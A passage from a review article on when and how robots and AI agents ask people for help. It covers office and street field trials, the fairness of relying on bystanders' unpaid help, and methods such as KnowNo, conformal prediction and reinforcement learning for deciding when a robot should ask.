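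The researchers then tested the formula on another 100 people, each of whom met two versions of the robot 20 times. The robot using the full formula got at least as much help as the other versions with fewer requests. On average, it asked 7.8 times and received help 3.8 times. A version that ignored differences between people asked 9.6 times and received help 3.3 times, and one that ignored busyness and past requests asked 10.4 times and received help 3.5 times.

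One consequence is that the robot asks helpful people more often. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could unfairly burden women, who tend to be more helpful or are expected to be. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly.

The exact probabilities are unlikely to hold in a real office, as the researchers acknowledge. Players lost only points by helping, and they had no colleagues who could have helped instead. The robot also never learned the building from people's guidance, though some players said they were helping so that it would improve. An agent's own principal has more to gain from answering, so the way help varied with busyness and repeated requests probably applies better to that person than the low overall rate of help does.

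### How to ask

Nanavati and colleagues cite Srinivasan and Takayama (2016), who found that people are more likely to help robots that ask politely. Nanavati and colleagues worded their own robot's request with "negative politeness", acknowledging the imposition and leaving the person free to refuse. Their paper also cites studies in which people were more willing to help robots that gave a reason, said the matter was urgent, or needed less help. Liang and colleagues add that people helped a robot faster when they thought it was autonomous than when they thought someone was operating it remotely.

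These findings are fairly compatible. For example, the request "Sorry to bother you. I can't read this label. Could you tell me the date?" gives a reason, asks for something small and is easy to decline.

Physical help is sometimes better requested without words. Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, put 24 people in virtual reality with a delivery robot that needed someone to move out of its way, press a traffic-light button or push it free. The robot asked by speaking, by expressing emotion, or by projecting a game onto the street. To get a push, for example, it projected Pac-Man in front of itself and ghosts further ahead, so that anyone pushing it would be chasing the ghosts.

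The games made people more willing to help, especially when helping took more physical effort. Spoken requests seemed less polite and made people more uncomfortable. Emotional expressions aroused empathy, but people had less confidence in the robot's competence. The speech result doesn't contradict the advice to be polite, because Yu and colleagues compared speech with other ways of asking, not polite wording with blunt wording. A robot also can't easily use a game to ask whether the brown food is curry, and people who pass the same robot every morning may tire of chasing ghosts.

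What people have seen others do can also matter. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) showed 210 US participants videos set in a city in 2050. One group saw people help robots, another saw robots help people, and a third saw people help each other. The help was always minor, such as warning of an approaching car or picking up litter. Participants then rated their own duty to help on a scale from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) to 10 (required).

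Participants who had watched robots help people rated their duty to help a robot at 4.3 on average, compared with 2.2 for those who had watched people help robots and 1.6 for those who had watched people help each other. All three groups rated their duty to help a person at about 4.5. Watching robots help people therefore nearly eliminated the difference between the two ratings, while watching people help robots reduced it much less. If the same is true on real streets, a company that wants passers-by to free its stuck robots should first have the robots help passers-by.

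That is far from certain, because participants rated the duty to help a robot in a video and didn't have to stop on their way to work. Chi and colleagues also found that people more familiar with delivery robots thought them more socially capable and, partly for that reason, felt less obliged to help them. People might therefore become less willing to help as the robots become common.

### Experiments with AI assistants

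Much recent work on AI assistants makes little use of the older research on interruptions. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of assistants that decide when to speak up, describes two fields that have developed "almost without citing each other". Researchers between 1999 and 2017 carefully analysed the burden of interruptions, but their systems could do little once they had someone's attention. Researchers since 2024 have capable agents but have rediscovered that burden only in pieces, for example by penalising false alarms or measuring mental load.

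One exception is *When Should AI Chime In? (2026)*, a benchmark for agents in group chats that traces its question back to Horvitz's 1999 paper. It keeps the agent's message fixed and compares the timing with what the people in the chat would have preferred. This separates badly timed messages from useless ones, which the experiment with programmers could not do.

*Jarvis (2026)* tested an agent that listens to a meeting and steps in when it detects a problem. Participants discussed a research paper while one of them planted errors. The agent spoke up by itself in the first part, and in the second it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. Its average rating for not being intrusive rose from 3.57 to 4.70, while ratings for choosing an appropriate moment hardly changed. The hand-raising part always came second, so people may just have got used to the agent, but they also preferred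 hand-raising when asked to choose. Iqbal and Horvitz's office workers similarly wanted to know about messages but decide for themselves when to switch. An agent with a non-urgent question can give people that control by showing that it has one and waiting.

These sessions were too short to show how people treat an agent they live or work with. Nanavati and colleagues' first game lasted 35 minutes, and Mark and colleagues say they can't tell whether their volunteers' stress would have faded or grown. An points to a better method from mobile health, where researchers randomise when an app sends prompts and measure what the person does next. An agent could do the same for months with questions that aren't urgent, asking some immediately and holding others until a break.

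According to An, the difficulty is that there is no agreed outcome to measure for general-purpose assistants. If the agent learned only from how often people replied, it would keep pestering the people most willing to reply, while learning only from how much work people finished would miss the stress that Mark and colleagues found.

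## Field trials of robots that ask people around them

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the CoBots, wheeled office robots without arms. The robots could find their way around a building to carry objects, deliver messages and escort visitors, but they couldn't press a lift button or pick up a parcel, so they asked people to do these things.

In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues describe how CoBot-2 used the lift. The robot stopped outside and asked someone to press the button, tap the robot's screen to show which of two lifts to take, and hold the door. Inside, it asked the person to press the button for its floor and say when they got there. People waiting for a lift were going to press the button anyway, so helping took little extra effort. The robot asked the people at either end of a delivery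 to load or unload the object, and they usually wanted the task done.

For two weeks, CoBot-2 ran for two hours each weekday on the upper four floors of an office building, where more than 100 occupants registered to use it. It completed 140 tasks, 66 of them involving the lift, and drove 8.7 km. The tasks took 9 hours and 13 minutes in total, including 1 hour and 2 minutes waiting for help with the lift and 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for people at the start or end of a task. The robot therefore spent a quarter of that time waiting for help, an average of one minute per task. It emailed the research group when it had waited more than five minutes, which seldom happened. Even people who had never booked a task helped it in and out of the lift.

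A helper could also name the wrong floor. The robot found out only when it left the lift and its sensor read a marker on the ceiling, and then it had to ask for help getting back in. The researchers therefore tested a program that read the floor number from the display inside the lift and asked a person only when it couldn't. Looking up the floor this way spared the helper some effort and removed a source of error. The robot still had to ask someone to press the button because it had no arms.

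### Waiting for help or going to find it

When CoBot needed help at a quiet lift, it could wait there, possibly for a long time, or go to an office and ask someone to walk back with it, which was quicker but interrupted their work. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) had the robot wait at the lift first. They based the time limit on the problem of a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. A skier who rents skis until the total rent equals the price of a pair, then buys, never pays more than twice the best possible amount. Similarly, the robot waits about as long as it would take to fetch someone, so the whole process takes at most about twice as long as fetching someone immediately.

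When the time runs out, the planner calculates an expected cost for each office and picks the lowest. With the symbols simplified, the formula is

Cost = T + p · [c + w · (B + h·U + (1 − e)·(F + R)) + (1 − w)·R] + (1 − p)·R

T is the penalty for travelling to the office, and p is the probability that someone is in. The penalty for interrupting that person is c, and w is the probability that they agree to help. Both c and w depend on how busy the person is, how recently the robot last asked them and how often it asks them each week. B is the penalty for walking back to the lift, h is the probability that someone else has arrived there by then, and U is the penalty for having fetched the first person unnecessarily. The probability that the person knows how to help is e, F is the penalty for a failed attempt, and R is the penalty for having to try elsewhere.

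Suppose one office is 20 seconds away, with a 50% chance that someone is in and a 50% chance that they would agree to help. Another is 60 seconds away, with chances of 90% and 80%. If having to try elsewhere adds 300 seconds and there are no other penalties, the expected total is 250 seconds for the nearer office and 187 for the farther one, so the robot should go to the farther one. If the person there is working to a deadline, and interrupting them counts as another 100 seconds, the farther office's total rises to 277 and the robot should go to the nearer one.

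In the exact version, R is the cost of the best plan for the remaining offices. Computing this for a whole building takes too long, so the researchers used a fixed penalty instead. The offices also had occupancy sensors, so the robot could look up whether someone was in.

The researchers based the formula on a survey of 50 people. Most thought the robot should try the lift before disturbing anyone in an office. People apparently mind a favour more when it proves unnecessary. If they had come to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% of respondents would have been willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if someone else had turned up.

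In simulations, a robot that only waited at the lift took an average of 5 minutes to find help on one floor and 10 on another. One that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under 3 minutes. A robot that combined the two methods took longer than that but less time than one that only waited. It visited half as many offices as the robot that went straight to them on the busier floor, and 20% fewer on the quieter one.

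The real robot's wait for help depended on how new it was. At first it only waited at the lift, and someone helped after about a minute on average, much sooner than expected from normal lift traffic, because people were following it around to see what it did. By the time the researchers tried the combined method, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to find someone. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because in the later trial the robot stopped waiting when it reached its time limit, but they suggest that a trial lasting a few days will overestimate how quickly people help.

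Rosenthal and Veloso describe the trial of the combined method as preliminary and don't report how many office workers agreed to come. An earlier study by the group found that office workers were willing to leave their desks to move chairs out of a robot's way. Still, most of the evidence for the planner comes from the simulations and the survey, and people may offer more help in a survey than they would give at work.

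### Asking the way across Munich

The Autonomous City Explorer (ACE) relied on help from strangers, unlike CoBot, whose helpers shared a building with it and could give it errands. *Extraction of Probabilistic Route Information Representations from Human-Robot Dialogs* (Bauer, 2010) describes how ACE travelled about 1.5 km from the Technical University of Munich to Marienplatz, the city's central square, without a map or GPS.

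ACE approached a passer-by, introduced itself and asked them to point the way. It took a picture in that direction and asked the person to mark the exact spot on its touch screen. The person then entered any further turns with buttons and could correct the route on the screen. Traffic noise made speech recognition unreliable, so ACE had none, but many people tried talking to the robot first.

The robot's journey took five hours and involved 38 people. *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (2009) reports that it made good progress until it reached a busy pedestrian area, where 21 onlookers stopped to investigate and talk to it. Bauer also attributes the slow pace partly to the number of conversations. But they lasted 1.5 minutes on average, or less than an hour in total, so most of the delay must have had other causes. *Navigation through urban environments by visual perception and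 interaction* (Mühlbauer, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2009) reports another successful run that also took about five hours but involved only 25 people.

One person sent ACE the wrong way. The robot always followed the most recent directions, so it kept going until it met an obstacle and had to ask again, and the next person corrected it. ACE had one simple check on people's answers. It asked how far away Marienplatz was, and if the answer was no shorter than the previous one, it asked whether the person was sure.

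Bauer then designed a more thorough check, which she tested with participants and a city map. It turns each description into a graph of turns and distances and compares it with the robot's current estimate of the route. Two descriptions can match even if one is rotated, skips a section or includes an extra one. If they conflict, the robot can ask about the part that doesn't fit, and it discards descriptions that remain implausible. The robot needs a second person only to settle the disagreement, so asking about that part is better than asking for the whole route again. The robot also gives each direction a certainty value, based partly on how often people get directions wrong.

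ACE's successor, IURO, had a moving face and could understand speech. *The Interactive Urban Robot* (Weiss, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) reports six runs in the centre of Munich, lasting more than 24 hours in total. IURO interacted with about 100 pedestrians, and 36 of these interactions included a full conversation about the route. According to Reuters' *Robot gets from A to B by asking the way* (2012), it could follow directions of up to five steps from one person, and it asked someone else to confirm that it had arrived. Its developers said that it would always reach its destination eventually unless someone deliberately misled it, its batteries ran out or it short-circuited.

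Both teams left out the map on purpose, to study how a robot can learn from people. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, robots will always have gaps in their knowledge because situations change. That is true, but the way to Marienplatz is no longer a good example, because a robot with a digital map and GPS can look up the route in a second without bothering anyone. Asking passers-by makes more sense for recent changes that the map may not show, such as a footpath that closed that morning.

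Asking for directions can also be worthwhile inside buildings, where a robot may have no map. Liang and colleagues drove a robot around two university buildings and asked people the way to places 2 to 20 metres away, such as a lift or a water fountain. In one version, the robot's screen showed the operator's face. In the other, the screen showed a sound wave and the operator used a robotic voice, so the robot seemed autonomous. People gave directions for 34 of 51 requests (67%) when they could see the operator, and for 34 of 151 (23%) when the robot seemed autonomous. They also offered extra help, such as walking the robot there or opening a door, more often when the screen showed the operator's face (26% compared with 3%).

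The face may not account for the whole difference, because the "autonomous" robot's screen went black whenever the operator stopped talking. Even when the operator was visible, one person told the robot to die, which was the most hostile response in the study.

Only 3 of the 68 sets of directions included a distance or an angle. In 47 of the 68, a gesture supplied something the words left out, as when someone pointed and said, "Yeah, that way". A robot that only transcribed speech would not have understood most of the people who helped it.

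### Stuck on the pavement

Sidewalk delivery robots already have maps, so they mostly need help with obstacles, though many don't ask for it. *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025) used observations, interviews, online posts and surveys to study Starship's delivery robots in Tallinn. An earlier study by Dobrosovestnova, Isabel Schwaninger and Astrid Weiss looked at robots stuck in snow, some of which got going again after a passer-by pushed them. People in Tallinn often took some pride in the robots, even if they had no use for them. But Dobrosovestnova found that helping a stuck robot could look like care, work or an unnecessary dependency, and that what happened on the street influenced the robots' design.

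A robot that speaks to every passer-by would get more attention than a silent one, but it would also bother many people who can't or don't want to help. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a less intrusive way to ask in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*. They built a white robot that looked like a delivery robot and put a puddle with leaves in its path. When the robot stopped, a pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw the robot's view, with the puddle highlighted and a request for help, and could answer aloud. Two researchers secretly controlled the robot.

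People helped 29 times in 15.5 hours. The researchers also estimated how many people walked past, which gives a rough idea of how rare help was:

| Place on campus | Hours | People passing per minute | Times someone helped | People passing for each time someone helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement outside a faculty building | 6.5 | 7.3 | 14 | About 200 |
| Main pedestrian path | 5.5 | 28.2 | 10 | About 930 |
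| Courtyard | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5 | About 210 |

During the study, the researchers added a waving flag and then a beep. The beep made more people look, but neither clearly increased help. Of 21 people who noticed the robot, left without helping and agreed to an interview, nine hadn't realised that it needed anything, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but didn't intervene, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified. One thought that university staff would come.

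People who looked inside nearly always helped, usually with something like "Yeah, just keep going". Yu and colleagues contrast this with IURO, which got full directions in only about a third of its encounters, and argue that people stay more committed when they start the interaction themselves. The comparison is biased towards the peephole, though, because anyone willing to squat beside a robot is already unusually interested in it, whereas IURO asked people directly. Averaged over each trial, IURO got about 1.5 full sets of directions an hour and the peephole robot got help 1.9 times an hour, but giving full directions is a bigger favour. The peephole's main advantage is that it left thousands of people alone. It would suit a robot that can wait half an hour, but a robot carrying hot food would do better to ask aloud.

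Ten of the 24 helpers interviewed said the robot's uncertainty made them trust it more, and only one trusted it less. Some thought it was intelligent enough to know when to ask, and some thought it would learn from their answers. Four gave its learning as a reason for helping. But researchers were driving the robot, so it learned nothing. A company that benefits from people believing its robot learns should make sure that it does.

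In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) looked at help that robots receive without asking for it. They followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton and recorded about six hours of video over three days. Pedestrians slowed down behind robots, moved apart to let them through and guessed which way they would turn. In one clip, a robot swerves around some bin bags towards a person pushing a buggy, who has already moved over to the shop fronts. The person stops to let the robot pass, then blows out their cheeks in exasperation. Most people would expect a pedestrian to give way to the buggy, but the robot treated the encounter as obstacle avoidance.

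In another clip, a robot brakes for one pedestrian, and a second takes this as an invitation to cross, but the robot then starts moving towards them. Reeves and colleagues argue that such encounters are accommodation, not collaboration, because people do nearly all the adjusting. They give convincing examples of how people accommodate robots, but deliberately didn't count how often this happens or how much time it takes.

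Serve Robotics, an American delivery company, wants its robots to ask people directly for help. The company has 2,000 robots in 20 cities and is developing a talking prototype called Maggie, according to Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help*. In a 2026 promotional video, Maggie asks a pedestrian at a crossing, "Excuse me, could you push the button for me?", thanks them and crosses beside them. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Axios that the company had solved "the final pieces of the puzzle" for robots to integrate fully into society.

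The request is well chosen because someone waiting to cross would probably press the button anyway, like the people at CoBot's lift, and can see immediately what the robot needs. If nobody is there, the robot could wait or take another route. The video can't show how often pedestrians would agree, or how they would feel about repeated requests.

### Ordinary favours or unpaid work

People disagree about whether companies should rely on this kind of help. On one view, pressing a button for a robot is ordinary civility, like holding a door, and such favours help people accept robots as part of public life. In Veloso and colleagues' design, the robot runs errands for people and they help it in return. Bauer reports a survey that found high acceptance and willingness to help among bystanders and people who had interacted with ACE. Many of the people who helped the peephole robot enjoyed helping,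 and several said they felt closer to the robot afterwards. Three described a relationship in which robots serve people and people sometimes help robots.

The other view is that companies are getting free labour from people who never agreed to provide it. Dobrosovestnova and Tim Reinboth explored this tension in an earlier paper on helping as work and as care. Reeves and colleagues point to the burden of making room for machines that can't return the courtesy. The person with the buggy hadn't ordered anything and had no chance to refuse. Yu and colleagues are enthusiastic about bystander help, but warn that it could place an unfair burden on the public and that attempts to attract more helpers could become manipulative. They also mention San Francisco residents who called for a ban on delivery robots because of concerns about public safety and job losses.

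Each side's evidence has a gap. Most of the people who reported enjoying the experience had chosen to help an unusual research robot, and ACE and IURO weren't making deliveries for a company. Their answers don't show how the hundreds who walked past felt, or how people feel when they meet the same commercial robot every morning. The critics have shown that people do things for robots without being paid, but nobody in these studies measured how much time this help takes or asked a representative sample of pedestrians whether they mind.

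Requests that take each pedestrian only a few moments can add up across a company's fleet. If each of Serve's 2,000 robots asked for ten button presses a day, and each press took ten seconds, pedestrians would spend about 56 hours a day helping them, equivalent to seven people working eight-hour shifts. It's reasonable for a pedestrian to consider this a small favour and for a city to ask what the company gives back.

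Whether people can refuse to help matters more than how many seconds the help takes. A pedestrian can ignore Maggie's request, but someone with a buggy can't ignore a robot that is blocking the pavement. The objection to unpaid work is therefore stronger against robots that make people move than against robots that ask politely for a button press. It's also stronger when the helper gets nothing in return. An office worker who helps CoBot can send it to fetch a printout the next day, while a pedestrian who frees a delivery robot is usually helping a stranger get their dinner. In the earlier experiment, videos of helpful robots increased people's sense of duty towards robots, which suggests that this exchange matters to people, though the experiment measured only what they said.

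Companies can also reduce the need for favours, as CoBot's researchers did when they replaced the question about floors with a camera. Delivery companies, like robotaxi companies, already send many uncertain navigation decisions to paid remote supervisors. A supervisor can tell a robot that a puddle is safe to cross, so there is little reason to ask a bystander unless public involvement is itself a goal. It makes more sense to ask someone nearby when the robot needs a crossing button pressed or a push out of the snow, because nobody can do these things remotely.

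### What the field and the laboratory can each show

Field trials can show how often people notice a robot and stop for it, which laboratory studies usually can't because researchers put the robot in front of participants. In the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, playful requests made people more willing to help. The campus robot's peephole also relied on playfulness, but most people walked past without noticing the robot. The virtual-reality result may still hold for people who are paying attention, but a designer who used it to predict how much help a robot would get on a busy path would greatly overestimate the amount.

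Liang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that people help a robot faster when it seems autonomous. The earlier study measured how quickly people helped, while Liang and colleagues counted how many helped at all, and the robots and tasks also differed. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that either result would hold for a new robot, but only Liang and colleagues' field study recorded how many people refused to help a robot in a corridor.

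Laboratory experiments are better than field trials for finding out why people help. CoBot's waiting time changed when both its method and its novelty had changed, and the peephole robot got new signals as it moved between locations, so neither trial can isolate the effect of one change. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a request, keep everything else the same, and measure how helping affects people's work and mood. None of these field trials measured whether the office worker who went to the lift lost their train of thought. People who refuse can be especially hard to study. Liang and colleagues couldn't analyse video of people who turned the robot down, because those people hadn't consented.

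Researchers can combine the two methods by randomising whether and how robots ask for help in the field. Serve's fleet is large enough to do this at thousands of crossings. Some robots could ask aloud, some could show a sign and some could wait for a person to press the button unprompted. The company could then count how many people help, how many walk on and how many start avoiding the robot after meeting it every day for a month.

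## Robot experiments on when to call for help

CoBot's designers knew it would need help at every lift, but it is harder to predict when a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language will need help. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot has to recognise that it can't tell which bowl they mean. Language models often make a confident but wrong choice.

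### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this problem with KnowNo, which much later work extends or uses for comparison. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program reads the probability of each letter. Comparing single letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend on their length.
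3. The program discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers that contain the right one a chosen fraction of the time. The method requires a calibration set of example situations in which somebody has marked the right action.

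Suppose a designer has nine examples and wants the right action to survive step 3 in 80% of new situations. The model gave the nine right actions these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

With N examples and an allowed error rate of ε, the program counts down the list to position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.30. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the curry away. If the model gives the fridge 0.55 and the freezer 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives the fridge 0.80 and the freezer 0.12, only the fridge is above the threshold, so the robot uses the fridge.

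This works because a new situation from the same source as the nine examples is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the ranking: above the highest, between two neighbours, or below the lowest. In eight of those places, the right action has a probability of at least 0.30. The method works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model gives right actions lower probabilities, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. A stricter target also lowers the threshold. At 90%, it falls to 0.10, and the robot asks about the freezer in the second case too.

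Nine examples are too few, because an unlucky sample could put the threshold far from where it should be. Ren and colleagues used 400 and set the threshold cautiously enough that 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. Labelling them took 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. For multi-step tasks, they calibrated on the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct action at any step, so the target applies to the whole task.

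They tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on an arm that sorted toy food according to someone's partly stated tastes. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total passes a fixed level. The researchers tuned that level so that both methods would produce about the same share of right plans:

| Robot and method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks in which the robot asked |
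|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen robot, no questions | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting arm, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting arm, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting arm, no questions | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo asked less than Simple Set, but it still asked for help in 67 of every 100 kitchen tasks. This produced about 25 more correct plans, so well over half of the questions probably made no difference. Many of the requests were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen should need to ask less. With the older model GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of tasks, but only by asking for help in 86% of tasks.

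The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples, the text describes the scene correctly, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last condition failed in the kitchen, where 87% of the robot's plans were right but it completed 76% of tasks. The guaranteed rate is also an average, so a robot could meet an 85% target by handling every easy request correctly and failing most of the hard ones.

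### What later work has changed

Several researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) argue that conformal planners ask too often at high targets because their language models weren't trained to produce small sets. Their training adds a penalty when a wrong action passes the threshold along with the right one. In the curry example, if the fridge is right, the penalty is proportional to 0.05, the amount by which the freezer's 0.35 exceeds the threshold. If the right action falls below the threshold, ordinary training applies without the penalty, so the model learns to keep the right action before it learns to exclude others. In tests, mostly in a simple grid world, the resulting planners asked for help less often than ones trained without the penalty.

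*Introspective Planning* (2024) instead has the model explain its reasoning before the conformal step. In the paper's examples, KnowNo acts on one request it should have asked about and asks about another that was clear, while the new method handles both correctly. Reasoning first doesn't always help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a model prompted to reason step by step found ambiguity nearly everywhere, and in some versions the robot asked almost every time.

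Yuan and colleagues' main change is to stop assuming that the robot can carry out any action it chooses. Their system draws ten possible movements from the robot's controller, predicts the outcome of each, and describes it in words. A second model then selects from these descriptions and "none of the above", keeping the options that pass a conformal threshold. If several options remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and learns from the correction.

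For example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, but all ten movements the model can choose from put it in the right-hand hole. A model that only compares these options picks the right-hand hole. The researchers therefore have the model first list what the user might mean, including that they are left-handed, which raises the probability of "none of the above".

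With this rule, people intervened during 6% of a real robot arm's steps when it moved a cup and 5% when it inserted a block. When a person watched constantly and took over at will, the figures were 10% and 6%. When the robot called for help because several copies of its controller disagreed, they were 16% and 26%. Such disagreement is a poor reason to call for help, since the controllers may simply have chosen different good ways to grasp a cup. However, the comparison favours systems that ask questions, because it counts a whole question as one step of intervention. The rule can also make the robot ask for the wrong kind of help. If one movement and "none of the above" both remain as options, the robot asks for clarification even if the instruction was clear and the doubt is about its own ability.

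*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds a separate set of options for each robot in a team, so a person can see which robot needs help. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) deals with people who give wrong corrections. Its agent can check a claim against the world or question the speaker before accepting it. For example, if someone says the milk is in the cupboard, a robot that can open the cupboard can look inside first.

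### Household robots trained to ask

KnowNo decides whether to ask by applying a rule to the model's output. A robot can also learn when to ask through reinforcement learning. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, did this with a simulated household robot. A user asks for "the cup" in a home that contains several. The robot has to explore, find the candidates, ask yes-or-no questions about colour, location or size, and deliver the right cup. At each step, it can use one of 116 ready-made skills or ask a question. Its reward has five parts:

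reward = success + subgoal reached + useful question − question over budget − small time penalty

Another language model determines in advance which questions are useful. It has access to the full state of the simulated home, including which cup the user wants, and lists the best sequences of questions. If four cups are on one table, asking "Is it the red cup?" earns a reward, but asking "Is it on the table?" doesn't. The normal budget is the smallest number of questions that can identify the object.

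| Robot | Success in new homes | Success with harder ambiguities | Questions in new homes, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Reward for success and subgoals, but not for questions | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Same model, trained to copy about 40,000 successful runs | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o using camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
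| GPT-4o with a complete text description of the home and worked examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 |

The robot rewarded only for success never asked a question or completed a task, presumably because it almost never got through the whole sequence by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Adding rewards for subgoals led the robot to ask plenty of questions, but most were poor, so it needed feedback on the questions themselves.

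GPT-4o did very well when it received a complete description of the home, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding and remembering the objects. It is a 2024 model, so its poor score with camera images shows little about what current models could do. Even the best trained robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. When the researchers allowed up to four extra questions without a penalty, success and the number of questions both rose. A program given the identity of the right cup answered every question, so the experiment can't show how long a person would tolerate being asked.

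A robot could also ask fewer questions by making each one easier to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) combines how much information a question is expected to provide with how easily a person can answer it. The paper's robot asks about visible attributes such as colour and shape, because a confusing question can lead to a wrong answer and then another question.

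*PACT* (2026) compares asking with silent inference over several days of household help. Robots that asked generally performed more consistently, especially when the person or the home changed from one day to the next. One of its measures divides accuracy by one plus the rate of asking, so a robot that asks every time and is right 80% of the time scores 0.40, while one that never asks and is right half the time scores 0.50. Whether that is fair depends on how much the person minds questions, but the formula uses a fixed penalty for asking.

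### Thea: asking as an ordinary tool

Thea, the robot system described at the start, gives its language model many tools, one of which is asking a person. The model wasn't trained to ask, but a standing instruction tells it to do so when "the instruction and current evidence are genuinely insufficient". Its questions can include pictures of the objects it is unsure about.

In one demonstration by Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a bottle of water. The robot drives to the pantry, moves closer to look and finds only other drinks. It asks which one to bring, and the user chooses orange juice. In another, the robot finds an unattended desk and reads its rules for tidying. It tells the user that it will throw away an empty bottle and leave everything else, then proceeds without waiting for a reply. Proceeding is reasonable here because someone could take the bottle back out of the bin.

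When a task ends, the model reviews its notes and proposes facts worth keeping. The program saves those with a high enough confidence score and shows them to the model at the start of later tasks. The experiments didn't test whether this prevents repeated questions. The measured trials covered moving and delivering objects, and Thea's questions appear only in demonstrations, with no count of missed or unnecessary ones. Reusing answers is also risky because an answer such as "orange juice" may reflect a lasting preference or only what the user wanted that afternoon. A robot that mistakes a passing choice for a lasting preference will stop asking when it should still ask.

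### Predicting whether help will work

All these systems ask because of something about the robot or its instructions. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) also consider whether the person's help is likely to be useful. Their robot explores unfamiliar ground while a remote operator supervises. When it gets stuck or keeps covering the same area, the operator can place a waypoint on the map for it to drive to. Operators, especially inexperienced ones, sometimes choose waypoints that don't help.

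The researchers trained a program to decide when to alert the operator. Its inputs are the robot's recent movements, the area explored, nearby obstacles and the time since the last alert. It learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after an intervention. These predictions help shape what the program learns about a situation, but a separate part estimates the long-term reward for alerting and for carrying on, and the robot chooses the option with the higher estimate.

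| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a time step | +1 |
| The explored area doesn't grow | −1 |
| The robot alerts, the operator intervenes and progress follows | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the area gained |
| The robot alerts, the operator intervenes and no progress follows | −1 |
| The robot alerts, nobody helps and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot alerts, nobody helps and it stays stuck | +1 |

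Any successful intervention earns more than 6, and the maximum is 11. A gain of 5 earns 10.9, so the formula mostly distinguishes help that worked from help that didn't. It doesn't penalize the robot for taking up the operator's time when help works, even if the robot would have recovered alone. To check whether the robot would have made the same progress without intervention, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

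The program learned from records of 134 simulated missions, supplemented with artificial interventions modelled on 27 real operators. The training method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the records, so that the program doesn't overestimate them based on too little data.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method in 100 simulated runs on new maps. The fixed-threshold rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. Another method, LinUCB, learned from the same records but considered only the immediate reward.

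| Alert method | Area explored with expert help (m²) | Area per alert with expert help (m²) | Area explored with novice help (m²) | Area per alert with novice help (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199.0 | 8.3 | 189.7 | 4.7 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 16.8 | 205.8 | 13.2 |
| Learned policy without the two predictions | 220.2 | 17.4 | 198.6 | 14.8 |
| Learned policy with only the prediction about the robot | 224.5 | 18.1 | 215.9 | 15.5 |
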